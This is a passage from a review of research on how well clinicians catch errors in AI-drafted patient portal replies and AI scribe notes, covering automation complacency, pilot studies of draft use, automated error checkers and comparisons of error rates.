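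The physicians' trust in the drafts was reasonable given what they noticed. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, and a physician who caught one error and missed three would have seen 17 apparently good drafts and one bad one. But their trust was based on a count of errors that was far too low, and nothing in the task corrected it. A clinic that surveyed its staff about AI drafts would have the same problem, because staff cannot report the errors they missed, which are the ones that most need reporting.

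Physicians' answers about helpfulness and workload are more dependable, since they can judge whether a task felt easier. But a draft that saves effort can still contain an error, and physicians may save some of that effort by not thinking the case through.

### Vigilance decrement and complacency

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less alert to errors because most drafts contained none. They write that the result "may have been" a vigilance decrement, a decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch for them.

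The idea goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments with radar operators in the 1940s. People watching a display for infrequent signals became markedly worse at detecting them within the first half hour. According to a retrospective cited in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, this is one of the most robust findings in research on attention. *Underload on the Road*, a study of drivers in partly automated cars, adds that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes and that a short task may show none. The decline is more likely in undemanding tasks.

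At one or two minutes a draft, 18 drafts would take 18 to 36 minutes, long enough for attention to fall. But more than one draft in five contained a flaw, which makes flaws more common than the signals in radar watching, and judging a patient's symptoms is more demanding than watching a dial. If a vigilance decrement caused the misses, physicians should have caught a larger share of the flawed drafts early in the series than late in it. Every error had a miss rate of at least 65%, which suggests that fading attention was at most part of the cause.

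Complacency is a separate explanation. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, describes automation complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, and warns that people do not always review AI-generated text reliably. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes it from the decline that comes with time on task. Complacent operators think a reliable system is more capable than it is, so they check it less even when they are fresh. A break would help a tired physician but would do little for one who trusts the next draft because the earlier ones were good.

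*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency about automation, describes an experiment in which researchers varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, but even with the least reliable automation, they caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Medical Economics lists further possibilities, including burnout and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the draft has offered a plausible one. The second fits the ketoacidosis case well. Vomiting and stomach pain are typical of both ketoacidosis and a stomach virus, so a physician who reads the draft's explanation first may find that it accounts for the symptoms. A failure to consider other diagnoses can't explain the misspelled drug name, which a physician would more likely miss by skimming, so the four errors probably got through for several reasons.

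### Studies in which finding errors was the task

Reviewers do much better when their main job is to look for errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 radiology reports with common mistakes, such as missing words and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest reader needed about 25 seconds per report. Radiologists found missing words less reliably in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues that also planted errors. The 12 readers detected 42% to 92% of these omissions, with a mean of 61.8%.

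The instruction to look for errors may not explain the whole difference from Biro's result, because many of the radiology errors were also easier to spot. A report that describes the left lung and concludes about the right one contradicts itself, whereas a reply that wrongly recommends fluids and rest for a stomach virus can be internally consistent.

In a harder task, reported in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians read medical consultations and hospital records next to AI-written summaries and highlighted anything important that the summary had left out. GPT-5 had identified these omissions beforehand, and the researchers had not planted them. GPT-5's labels agreed with clinicians' labels nearly as well as two clinicians' labels agreed with each other. In 38 reviews without software assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average. The best clinician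 found 70% and the worst found 20%.

These clinicians missed half of the omissions on GPT-5's list, even though they were co-authors of the paper, knew they were looking for omissions, had the source beside them, and spent about 11 minutes on each review. They missed these despite highlighting about 33 sentences per review. Only about 15% of those highlights matched an omission on the list, though some of the others may have been reasonable choices that the list lacked. Telling physicians to look harder would probably improve on the detection rates in Biro's study, but they would still miss many omissions.

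### How far the simulation resembles practice

A simulation can misestimate the miss rate if it gives physicians more or less time than they have in clinic. A primary care physician's usual inbox load works out to about 36 seconds a message, although many messages are refill requests or routine results. If participants can take longer than they would in clinic, the miss rate in practice is likely to be higher than the one measured. If the limit is tighter than in clinic, the rate in practice is likely to be lower. Time limits vary widely between studies. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of diagnostic advice, physicians had 75 minutes for six cases.

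The physicians had no real patient, which could have made them less or more careful than usual and so raised or lowered the miss rate. Clinicians don't check everything at work either. Those surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average.

The physicians also had no real patient's chart and no memory of the patient. This would raise the miss rate for some errors, since a physician who knows that a patient recently had surgery will think of a blood clot sooner. The chart would help less with ketoacidosis, which is often the first sign of diabetes in a child, before any diagnosis is on record, and not at all with outdated vaccine guidance. In practice, physicians can find some errors only by checking the chart, such as a draft that tells a patient to continue a medicine that another doctor has stopped. Busy physicians may well miss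 these more often than the errors in the simulation, because they have to open the record to find them.

Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were flawed, which is probably a higher share than in practice. The oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study saw a risk of severe harm in about 7% of responses, and newer models probably do better. Research on complacency suggests that physicians would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly warns that the figures from a mammography experiment with simulated AI advice cannot be applied directly to practice.

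A higher miss rate does not necessarily mean more harm, however. Suppose that 22 of 100 drafts are flawed and physicians miss 70% of the flaws, so about 15 flawed messages reach patients. If a better model produces only seven flawed drafts per 100 and physicians, now more complacent, miss 90% of the flaws, about six reach patients. Patients are safer with the better model, even though the physicians' review has become almost useless. But their safety then depends almost entirely on the model, and if an update made it worse, the physicians would be slow to notice.

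The simulation's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies. Some physicians would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft. If 40% of unaided physicians had missed them, the draft would account for less than half of a 70% miss rate. If only 5% had, the draft would account for nearly all of it. The lack of a comparison group does not change the miss rate, but it limits how much of that rate anyone can attribute to the AI.

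Indirect evidence suggests that unaided physicians would have done better. In the experiment on reliability, people working by hand caught more failures than people monitoring automation, and the oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study more often told patients to come in when they wrote their own replies. Unaided physicians may not have done better on the misspelled drug name, because physicians typing quickly make spelling mistakes too.

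In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing unaided, by editing a model's draft directly, or by giving the model instructions for revising it. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw occasional errors and signs of automation bias. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced new errors. Because the drafts were mostly sound, the study is better evidence of how physicians edit than of how many serious errors they miss.

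A planted-error study with an unaided group would combine the strengths of both designs, but none appears to exist for patient messages. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on how often people detect omissions, and only Biro's study involved messages. Its miss rates are therefore still based on 20 physicians, four errors and drafts from an earlier generation of models.

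## Use and editing of AI-drafted replies

The physicians in Biro's simulation had to deal with every draft. In a real inbox, clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. The number of bad drafts that reach patients therefore depends on which drafts clinicians choose to use and how carefully they check them.

### Offered, used, edited and checked

A system offers a draft when it displays one beneath the patient's message. A clinician uses the draft by clicking a button to start the reply from it, edits it by changing the text before sending, and checks it by comparing it with the patient's message, the chart or their own knowledge. The software logs offers and clicks, and researchers can measure editing by comparing the draft with the sent reply, but checking leaves no record.

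An unedited draft is hard to interpret because the clinician may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may have sent it unread, and the log looks the same in both cases. An edit doesn't show that the clinician caught the error, since several physicians in Biro's study changed part of a flawed draft and left the error in place. An unused draft is ambiguous too, because the clinician may have rejected it for a good reason or never looked at it.

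Patients may get the impression that somebody has checked an AI-drafted reply. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at UC San Diego that by default told patients the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar line in a Colorado pilot. Since the software supplied these words, they are not evidence that a doctor reviewed or edited the reply.

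Replies counted as using an AI draft can contain very little of its text. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, a much higher share than in any American pilot. But only 43% of those replies overlapped with the draft's wording by more than a minimal amount (about 10%), so the draft contributed noticeably to about a quarter of all replies. The researchers suspect that some clinicians clicked the wrong button and then deleted the draft.

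The share of drafts used also depends on which drafts researchers count. *Poetic or Prosaic?* describes a trial with 30 primary care physicians in which the system generated 66,200 drafts and displayed 21,073. The physicians used 2,264, which is 11% of the drafts displayed but 3% of those generated.

### The early pilots

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford who received drafts from GPT-4 for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Clinicians used the draft for an average of 20% of the replies that had one, with each clinician weighted equally. Together, they used about 14% of all available drafts. This figure is lower because clinicians with fewer messages tended to use drafts more often.

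The drafts saved no time. Replies took 12 seconds longer on average than before the pilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But clinicians' task load scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their work exhaustion scores also fell. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues plausibly suggest that starting a reply may take less mental effort with a draft already there. Still, the average clinician at Stanford used only about nine drafts in the five weeks, which seems too few to explain such a large drop. The pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, so some of the improvement may have come from enthusiasm for a new tool.

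Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who received none. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time did not change significantly.

The longer reading time is the best evidence in these data that physicians checked the drafts, but it is weak. Among physicians who received drafts immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. One of the published drafts has 103 words, which take about 26 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. Five extra seconds would be enough to glance at such a draft and decide whether to use it. Some physicians may have read it properly after clicking the button, when their time was logged as writing.

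The published examples show physicians checking drafts well. A draft for a patient with a sore elbow raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee, and explained that X-rays were unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. Another draft offered to prescribe the dose of a weight-loss drug that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries about the patient's holiday but questioned whether the dose was too high. Tai-Seale and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the tool, so they don't show how often physicians took such care.

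In a Colorado study by English and colleagues, clinicians and staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%) between September 2023 and March 2024. The physicians and other prescribing clinicians were more skeptical than Biro's volunteers. Only five of the 43 who answered the survey agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits, and 12 agreed that the risk of giving incorrect information was minimal. Nurses were much more positive, possibly because they received simpler messages.

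One Colorado draft recommended an appointment as soon as possible for a patient with a thin, yellowish liquid trickling from one nostril, partly to rule out a leak of the fluid that surrounds the brain. English and colleagues considered this advice suitable for a neurosurgery clinic but irrelevant in the clinic that received the message. Another physician might have kept the warning, so a rejected draft isn't necessarily wrong.

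Other pilots also found that clinicians rarely sent drafts as written. In a study by Afshar and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, physicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, physicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly unchanged. The physicians in Biro's study sent even flawed drafts unedited much more often than that. The difference may be partly because clinicians in a live inbox can choose a blank reply when they dislike a draft.

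### Whether drafts save time

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Mandal and colleagues analyzed the logs of 75 health professionals at NYU Langone Health from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a difference of about 7%.

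Staff chose when to use a draft, and they may have chosen messages that were quicker to answer anyway. Even if the drafts caused the whole difference, saving 24 seconds on 19.4% of replies averages only 4.7 seconds across all replies. Staff would lose more time than they saved if they spent more than about six seconds looking at each draft they didn't use.

Mandal and colleagues could not tell whether staff read the drafts they did not use. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes their estimate that reading such a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

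In the Dutch logs, when clinicians kept a substantial part of a draft, they spent a median of 53 seconds before starting the reply and 74 seconds writing it. When they began with a blank page, they spent 34 and 88 seconds. The total was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, so extra reading used up nearly all the time saved on writing. The extra reading is reasonable if it includes checking the draft, but a hospital that tries to cut it to save time may end up with less checking.

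### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated editing by comparing a model's draft reply to each test message with a reply that a clinician had written independently. They did not observe clinicians editing drafts. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system and used 144,000 of them to train models. They took test messages from the rest and added some partly synthetic ones.

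Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the study by Seegmiller and colleagues as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies. But the researchers explain that their hospital network did not permit the models' use on live messages. The announcement also warns that editing drafts may take doctors longer than writing replies themselves. This is possible, but the researchers have not yet measured editing time.

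The researchers used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text, to search the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. They then calculated recall (R), the share of the clinician's content that the draft already contained, and precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. They combined these into a single score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

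The best commercial model that Seegmiller and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a combined score of 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. They interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. If a clinician wanted to send ten sentences, a draft with those averages would contain about four of them among some 21 sentences, so the clinician would delete 17 and write six. Whether that is a quarter less work depends on how much effort it takes to delete a sentence compared with writing one. The score also doesn't count the effort of deciding which sentences to delete.

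When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24, so the best models' drafts were about as close to what a clinician wanted as a colleague's reply would have been. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of error. A clinician may rewrite three quarters of a sound draft because they would have put things differently. A draft that closely matches the clinician's own reply may also contain the same mistake.

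The researchers also sorted the replies' content by theme, which was more informative about safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who only corrected the draft's wording would not have added that question. Training the models on examples built around the themes raised their rate of symptom questions to 29%, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

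### Three ways of answering the same question

Sharma and colleagues recorded how nine Indian ophthalmologists edited drafts written by GPT-4o and how long the editing took. Three doctors, each using a different method, answered each of the 144 questions about cataract surgery. Two other participants then rated each answer without knowing which method was used.

| Way of answering | Average length (characters) | Average time (seconds) | Drafts changed | Average time when changed (seconds) | Harmful ratings |
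|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | 90 | 52 | – | – | 14 |
| Editing the draft directly | 335 | 28 | 34 of 144 | 50 | 7 |
| Giving the model instructions | 352 | 46 | 51 of 144 | 85 | 5 |

Direct editing was fast because the doctors left most drafts unchanged. Changing a draft took them about as long as writing an answer themselves. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The drafts were roughly 60 words long, so this was enough time to read one once, but not to look anything up. At least in this study, the doctors probably read most of the drafts they didn't edit.

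Doctors did not always agree with the advice they left in a draft. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the shower, but left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Others told the researchers that they also let such differences pass. The advice may have been safe, but the patient received the model's recommendation under the doctor's name.

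The doctors caught some clear mistakes. One draft assured patients that surgeons put no needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected this to say that some steps use needles. Another draft recommended fasting for six hours, which suits a general anesthetic, but most cataract patients have a local one and need to fast for only two. Only 27 of the 142 edits that the researchers classified corrected wrong or ambiguous content. The doctors more often deleted unnecessary detail (63) or added something missing (43).

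Each method of writing answers had different faults. The answers doctors wrote unaided were short, and doctors worried about forgetting items when a question called for a long list. Direct editing left grammatical slips or informal phrasing in nine answers, as well as advice that doctors disagreed with but tolerated. When doctors instructed the model to make edits, it made the wrong change five times. For example, it removed the second sentence when one doctor asked it to remove the third. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the doctors catch these mistakes.

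The unaided answers received the most harmful ratings, which favors using drafts. Very short answers can be dangerous because of what they leave out. One told patients that they did not need complete bed rest and could resume their daily activities, but did not mention any activities to avoid. However, the raters were the same nine doctors, and they may have missed in other people's answers what they missed in their own. Cataract surgery is also a routine subject, so these results may not apply to messages from people with undiagnosed illnesses.

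### The errors in drafts that clinicians chose

Researchers need to know what was wrong with the AI drafts clinicians used to learn which errors clinicians miss in practice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, by Wenyuan Chen, Fateme Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford, comes closest to providing this information. The researchers had about 147,000 patient messages from late 2024 and early 2025, each with the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent.

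The study began with a taxonomy of errors. Physicians and researchers listed 37 kinds of error from experience, and a language model then went through 1,000 messages and proposed 13 more. A physician reorganized the list into 59 specific errors in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, privacy and security, accessibility, and bias and stigmatization. The errors range from greeting the patient by the wrong name to failing to send an urgent case for care.

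The researchers then built another LLM judge that checks each draft for errors and assigns any draft with an error one or more of the 59 codes. An enhanced version also receives up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent, so that it can compare the draft with local practice.

To test the checker, one physician reviewed 100 drafts and found at least one error in 57 of them, nearly always in clinical reasoning. The researchers had chosen half of these 100 from drafts that the checker had flagged, but it flagged about one in five of the full set of 1,570, so the 57% error rate does not apply to all drafts.

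The sample gives a rough lower limit on the error rate. Even if all 50 flagged drafts had errors, at least seven of the 50 unflagged ones (14%) must have had them too. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the full set gives 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 31%. So perhaps three in ten ordinary drafts, and possibly many more, contained an error by this physician's standard. That standard was strict and included breaches of clinic procedure that would not endanger anyone.

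The table compares the checker with the physician. Sensitivity is the share of the errors found by the physician that the checker also found, and precision is the share of the checker's flags that the physician agreed with.

| Level of detail | Version | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Basic | 57.5% | 46.7% |
| Domain | With past replies | 64.4% | 59.5% |
| Specific error | Basic | 29.4% | 22.7% |
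| Specific error | With past replies | 57.8% | 44.0% |

Past replies helped the checker considerably, but the better version still missed about four in ten specific errors, and more than half of its flags were wrong. Its sensitivity is probably lower in ordinary use, because most complete misses occur in unflagged drafts, which made up only half of the sample but about four fifths of the full set. The checker often overlooked breaches of local procedures, which clinics may never have written down, and often called clear instructions ambiguous. The comparison also depends on one physician's labels, and another physician might well have labeled the drafts differently.

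The researchers then ran the better version on all 1,570 drafts and compared the drafts clinicians had used with the rest. The 132 used drafts contained 36 flagged errors, or 0.27 per draft. The 1,438 unused drafts contained 989, or 0.69 per draft. Clinicians seem to have avoided many bad drafts. Used drafts were much less likely to answer the question incompletely, and less likely to contain another patient's data or the wrong name.

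A few errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. These included failing to direct a patient to more urgent care (1.1 percentage points more common), departing from clinical guidelines (0.9 points) and leaving out advice on what to do if things got worse (0.4 points). The researchers conclude that clinicians miss subtle errors, as the researchers had expected.

This is plausible and fits the missed emergencies in Biro's study, but the evidence is very weak. One error among 132 drafts changes a frequency by about 0.8 percentage points, so each of these differences amounts to at most two errors. The counts also rely on the checker's flags, more than half of which the physician rejected in the test. The researchers counted errors in the drafts, not in the sent replies, so clinicians may have corrected some before sending. The overall difference between used and unused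 drafts is much better established than the pattern of subtle errors.

### An estimate of how many risky messages go out

No study has counted the dangerous messages that patients receive because a clinician used a bad draft, but figures from three studies allow a rough estimate. Suppose a system offers 1,000 drafts and clinicians use 20% of them, as at Stanford in 2023. Suppose also that 7.1% of the used drafts could cause severe harm, the share in the Boston study of oncologists, and that clinicians miss the danger in 65% to 75% of those, as Biro's physicians did with planted errors. Patients would then receive about 9 to 11 dangerous messages.

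- Used drafts: 1,000 × 0.20 = 200
- Risky drafts among them: 200 × 0.071 = 14.2
- Risky messages sent: 14.2 × 0.65 = 9.2, or 14.2 × 0.75 = 10.7

About 9 to 11 risky messages would go out, or roughly one in every 20 sent from a draft.

Strictly speaking, these figures cannot be multiplied together, because none of the percentages describes the drafts left over from the step before. The 7.1% refers to all of GPT-4's drafts for fictional cancer patients, not to the drafts that busy clinicians picked from a mixed inbox. Oncologists had noticed all of the dangers it counts, so it is odd to apply a miss rate to them. The miss rate comes from planted errors, some of which may not have threatened severe harm. The 20% is also uncertain, and using Colorado's 12% instead lowers the result to about six messages.

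Which drafts clinicians choose to use could change the result more than any of this. If they tend to reject dangerous drafts, fewer than 7.1% of the used ones will be risky. At Stanford, used drafts had about 42% as many flagged errors as the average draft. If severe risks fell by the same proportion, about six of the 200 drafts would be risky, and clinicians would miss about four of them at Biro's miss rates. But the risks left in the drafts they use are probably the hardest to see. If clinicians missed 90% of these, they would miss about five of the six.

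Clinicians' choice of drafts could also increase the number of risky messages they send, because they may choose drafts that read well but fail to tell a patient to come in. If this made 10% of the used drafts risky and clinicians missed 90% of the dangers, they would send 18 risky messages. The Stanford data suggest fewer errors overall among used drafts, but they include too few missed emergencies to show whether selection raises or lowers the number of the most serious errors.

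Newer models should produce fewer risky drafts, but clinicians will probably use a larger share of them, since clinicians in the comparison by Cao and colleagues expected to do less editing. Suppose that only 2% of a better model's drafts are risky, that clinicians use 60% of the drafts, and that complacency raises the miss rate to 90%. Of 1,000 drafts, about 11 risky ones would still go out. Each patient would be safer, because those 11 would be spread over 600 messages instead of 200, but the clinic would send as many dangerous messages as before.

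Some of these patients would have received a bad answer from an unaided clinician. A hospital with archives like Stanford's could replace the estimate with a count. Physicians would review a random sample of the final replies sent to patients, with access to the chart but without knowing which replies began as AI drafts. The hospital would then compare the rates of dangerous errors in replies that began as drafts and those that didn't. Because clinicians choose which messages to answer from a draft, the hospital would also need to withhold drafts from some messages at random to learn how much of any difference the drafts caused.

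## Review of AI-written clinical notes

A clinician can ignore a draft reply but has to sign an AI scribe's note before it becomes part of the patient's record. In Great Britain, regulators do not count a scribe as a medical device if it summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review. Fox, Markham and colleagues point out in *One note in three* (2026) that this decision depends on the clinician's review.

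Clinicians mostly check a note against their own memory of the visit. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider health care, reports that products differ in whether they keep the recording. Even where a recording exists, replaying a 15-minute visit would probably use up the time the scribe had saved.

A physician checking a note from memory can readily catch a false statement, such as that a patient takes methadone, because the physician only has to recognize that it is wrong. To catch an omission, such as a patient's weight loss, the physician has to recall the missing fact unprompted, perhaps after seeing several more patients. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, argues that omissions may be the hardest errors to identify for this reason. In the planted-error study of messages, physicians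 caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they still had the patient's own words in front of them, so that result may not carry over to notes.

### What scribes leave out and what they invent

An AI scribe works in two steps and can make errors in either. Speech recognition first turns the conversation into a transcript. O'Kane and colleagues describe studies in which it often misheard or dropped brief sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. In a test with orthodontic dictation, one system changed the time a patient was told to wear a face mask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

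A language model then writes the note from the transcript, leaving out what it does not classify as clinically important. Products differ in what they include. O'Kane and colleagues found that when several AI scribes documented the same visit, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. Readers can therefore disagree about whether some missing details are omissions or were left out appropriately to keep the note concise.

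Biro's simulation at MedStar Health tested two commercial AI scribes. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, and a medical resident read the physician's lines aloud while a researcher read the patient's. Each product generated 22 notes from these readings. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes, an average of 2.9 per note across all 44. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. One note, for example, left out which ear was examined. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's.

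The residents had just read the conversation aloud, so they probably remembered it better than a physician would at the end of a clinic. But they could report only the errors they noticed, so if omissions are the hardest to notice, they made up a larger share of all errors than reported.

### The UC Davis pilot

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians judge AI-drafted notes about their own patients. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to evaluate 20 drafts, but most evaluated fewer, for a total of 356.

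The physicians looked for four kinds of error. An omission was something they would have included had they written the note. A hallucination was something that nobody had said. An accidental inclusion was something said in the visit that the draft recorded wrongly, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. Bias was anything that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable patient. The physicians rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

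| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the error was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another stated that a patient had diabetes, and a third left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue. Sixty-eight percent of the drafts had no quality concerns.

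Omissions were the most common error, but a larger share of hallucinations were serious (nine of 41 hallucinations, compared with seven of 64 omissions). These numbers are small, but a much larger study, summarized by O'Kane and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Doctors in that study annotated notes sentence by sentence and classified 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major.

The physicians usually completed the survey on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours afterward, and spent a median of 38 seconds on it, so they must have missed some omissions. But the survey asked specifically about omissions, which prompts physicians to think back over the visit in a way that signing a note ordinarily does not. The 18% figure is therefore probably lower than the true rate of omissions and higher than the rate physicians would notice in routine work.

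Taylor and colleagues also obtained the vendor's editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%.

An unedited note may have needed no edits, and the researchers did not compare these notes with the survey answers. If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the rated drafts (5.3%), seven or eight of those notes had one when the physician accepted them. The number could well be lower, because physicians presumably left a note alone more often when it was right. At the same rate, the 31 physicians would have received about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error during the two-month pilot. Even if they corrected nine in ten, about 40 would remain in patients' records.

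### Comparison with notes written by people

Errors in AI scribes' notes matter less if clinicians' own notes are just as bad. In 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the largest comparison of scribe products, in which 11 scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five recorded primary care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes on a modified version of the PDQI-9, a standard questionnaire on note quality, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the scribes' notes lower in every domain. According to TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the scribes were also less consistent than the people when a recording had background noise, speakers in face masks or speakers whose first language was not English.

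Rebecca Andrews, a physician who was not involved in the study, told TechTarget that the subtle errors worry her most. One of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, but the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. A busy reader could easily miss this error because nothing about the sentence looks odd.

PDQI-9 scores have the same weaknesses as other quality ratings. In an earlier study of emergency department notes, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. Thirty raters can still establish that one group of notes is better on average, but their scores don't show how many notes contained a dangerous error. The people in the comparison also knew they were writing for a study, and may have taken more care than a physician finishing notes in the evening.

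Studies of errors give a more mixed picture. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to hallucinate and include unnecessary detail. In a comparison by a scribe vendor, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of its product's notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Physicians rarely invent findings that often, so the reviewers were probably also counting reasonable inferences as hallucinations. People also leave out a great deal. In one study, nurses did not record half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud.

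### How the counting method sets the error rate

Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes had no access to a patient record.

Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 reviewed every note 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these as important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the note and transcript and tried to refute every candidate, under instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained were in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Many were duplicates,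 and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Some of these errors were alarming. One note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that treats heart attacks. Two products included made-up physical examination findings in notes on telephone consultations. Other notes recorded planned tests as done or gave the patient a made-up name. A scribe connected to the patient's record would probably get the name right, and the rate falls to 24.8% when made-up identities and dates are excluded.

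The researchers then tested how much the rate depended on their method. They took about a fifth of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors, and this time told Claude Opus 5 to keep a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

| Model | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
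| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third settling disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes and candidates were the same in every row. The share of notes containing an error ranged from about a quarter to nearly all, depending on the standard. Even with identical instructions, one model found errors in twice as many notes as the other.

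Clinician review did not settle which standard is right. A physician co-author and an independent clinician reviewed samples of the findings without knowing the models' decisions. They upheld 32 of 33 surviving findings, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. Clinicians' standard may therefore be closer to the generous one, though the two reviewers may also have tended to agree with any claim of error they were shown. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

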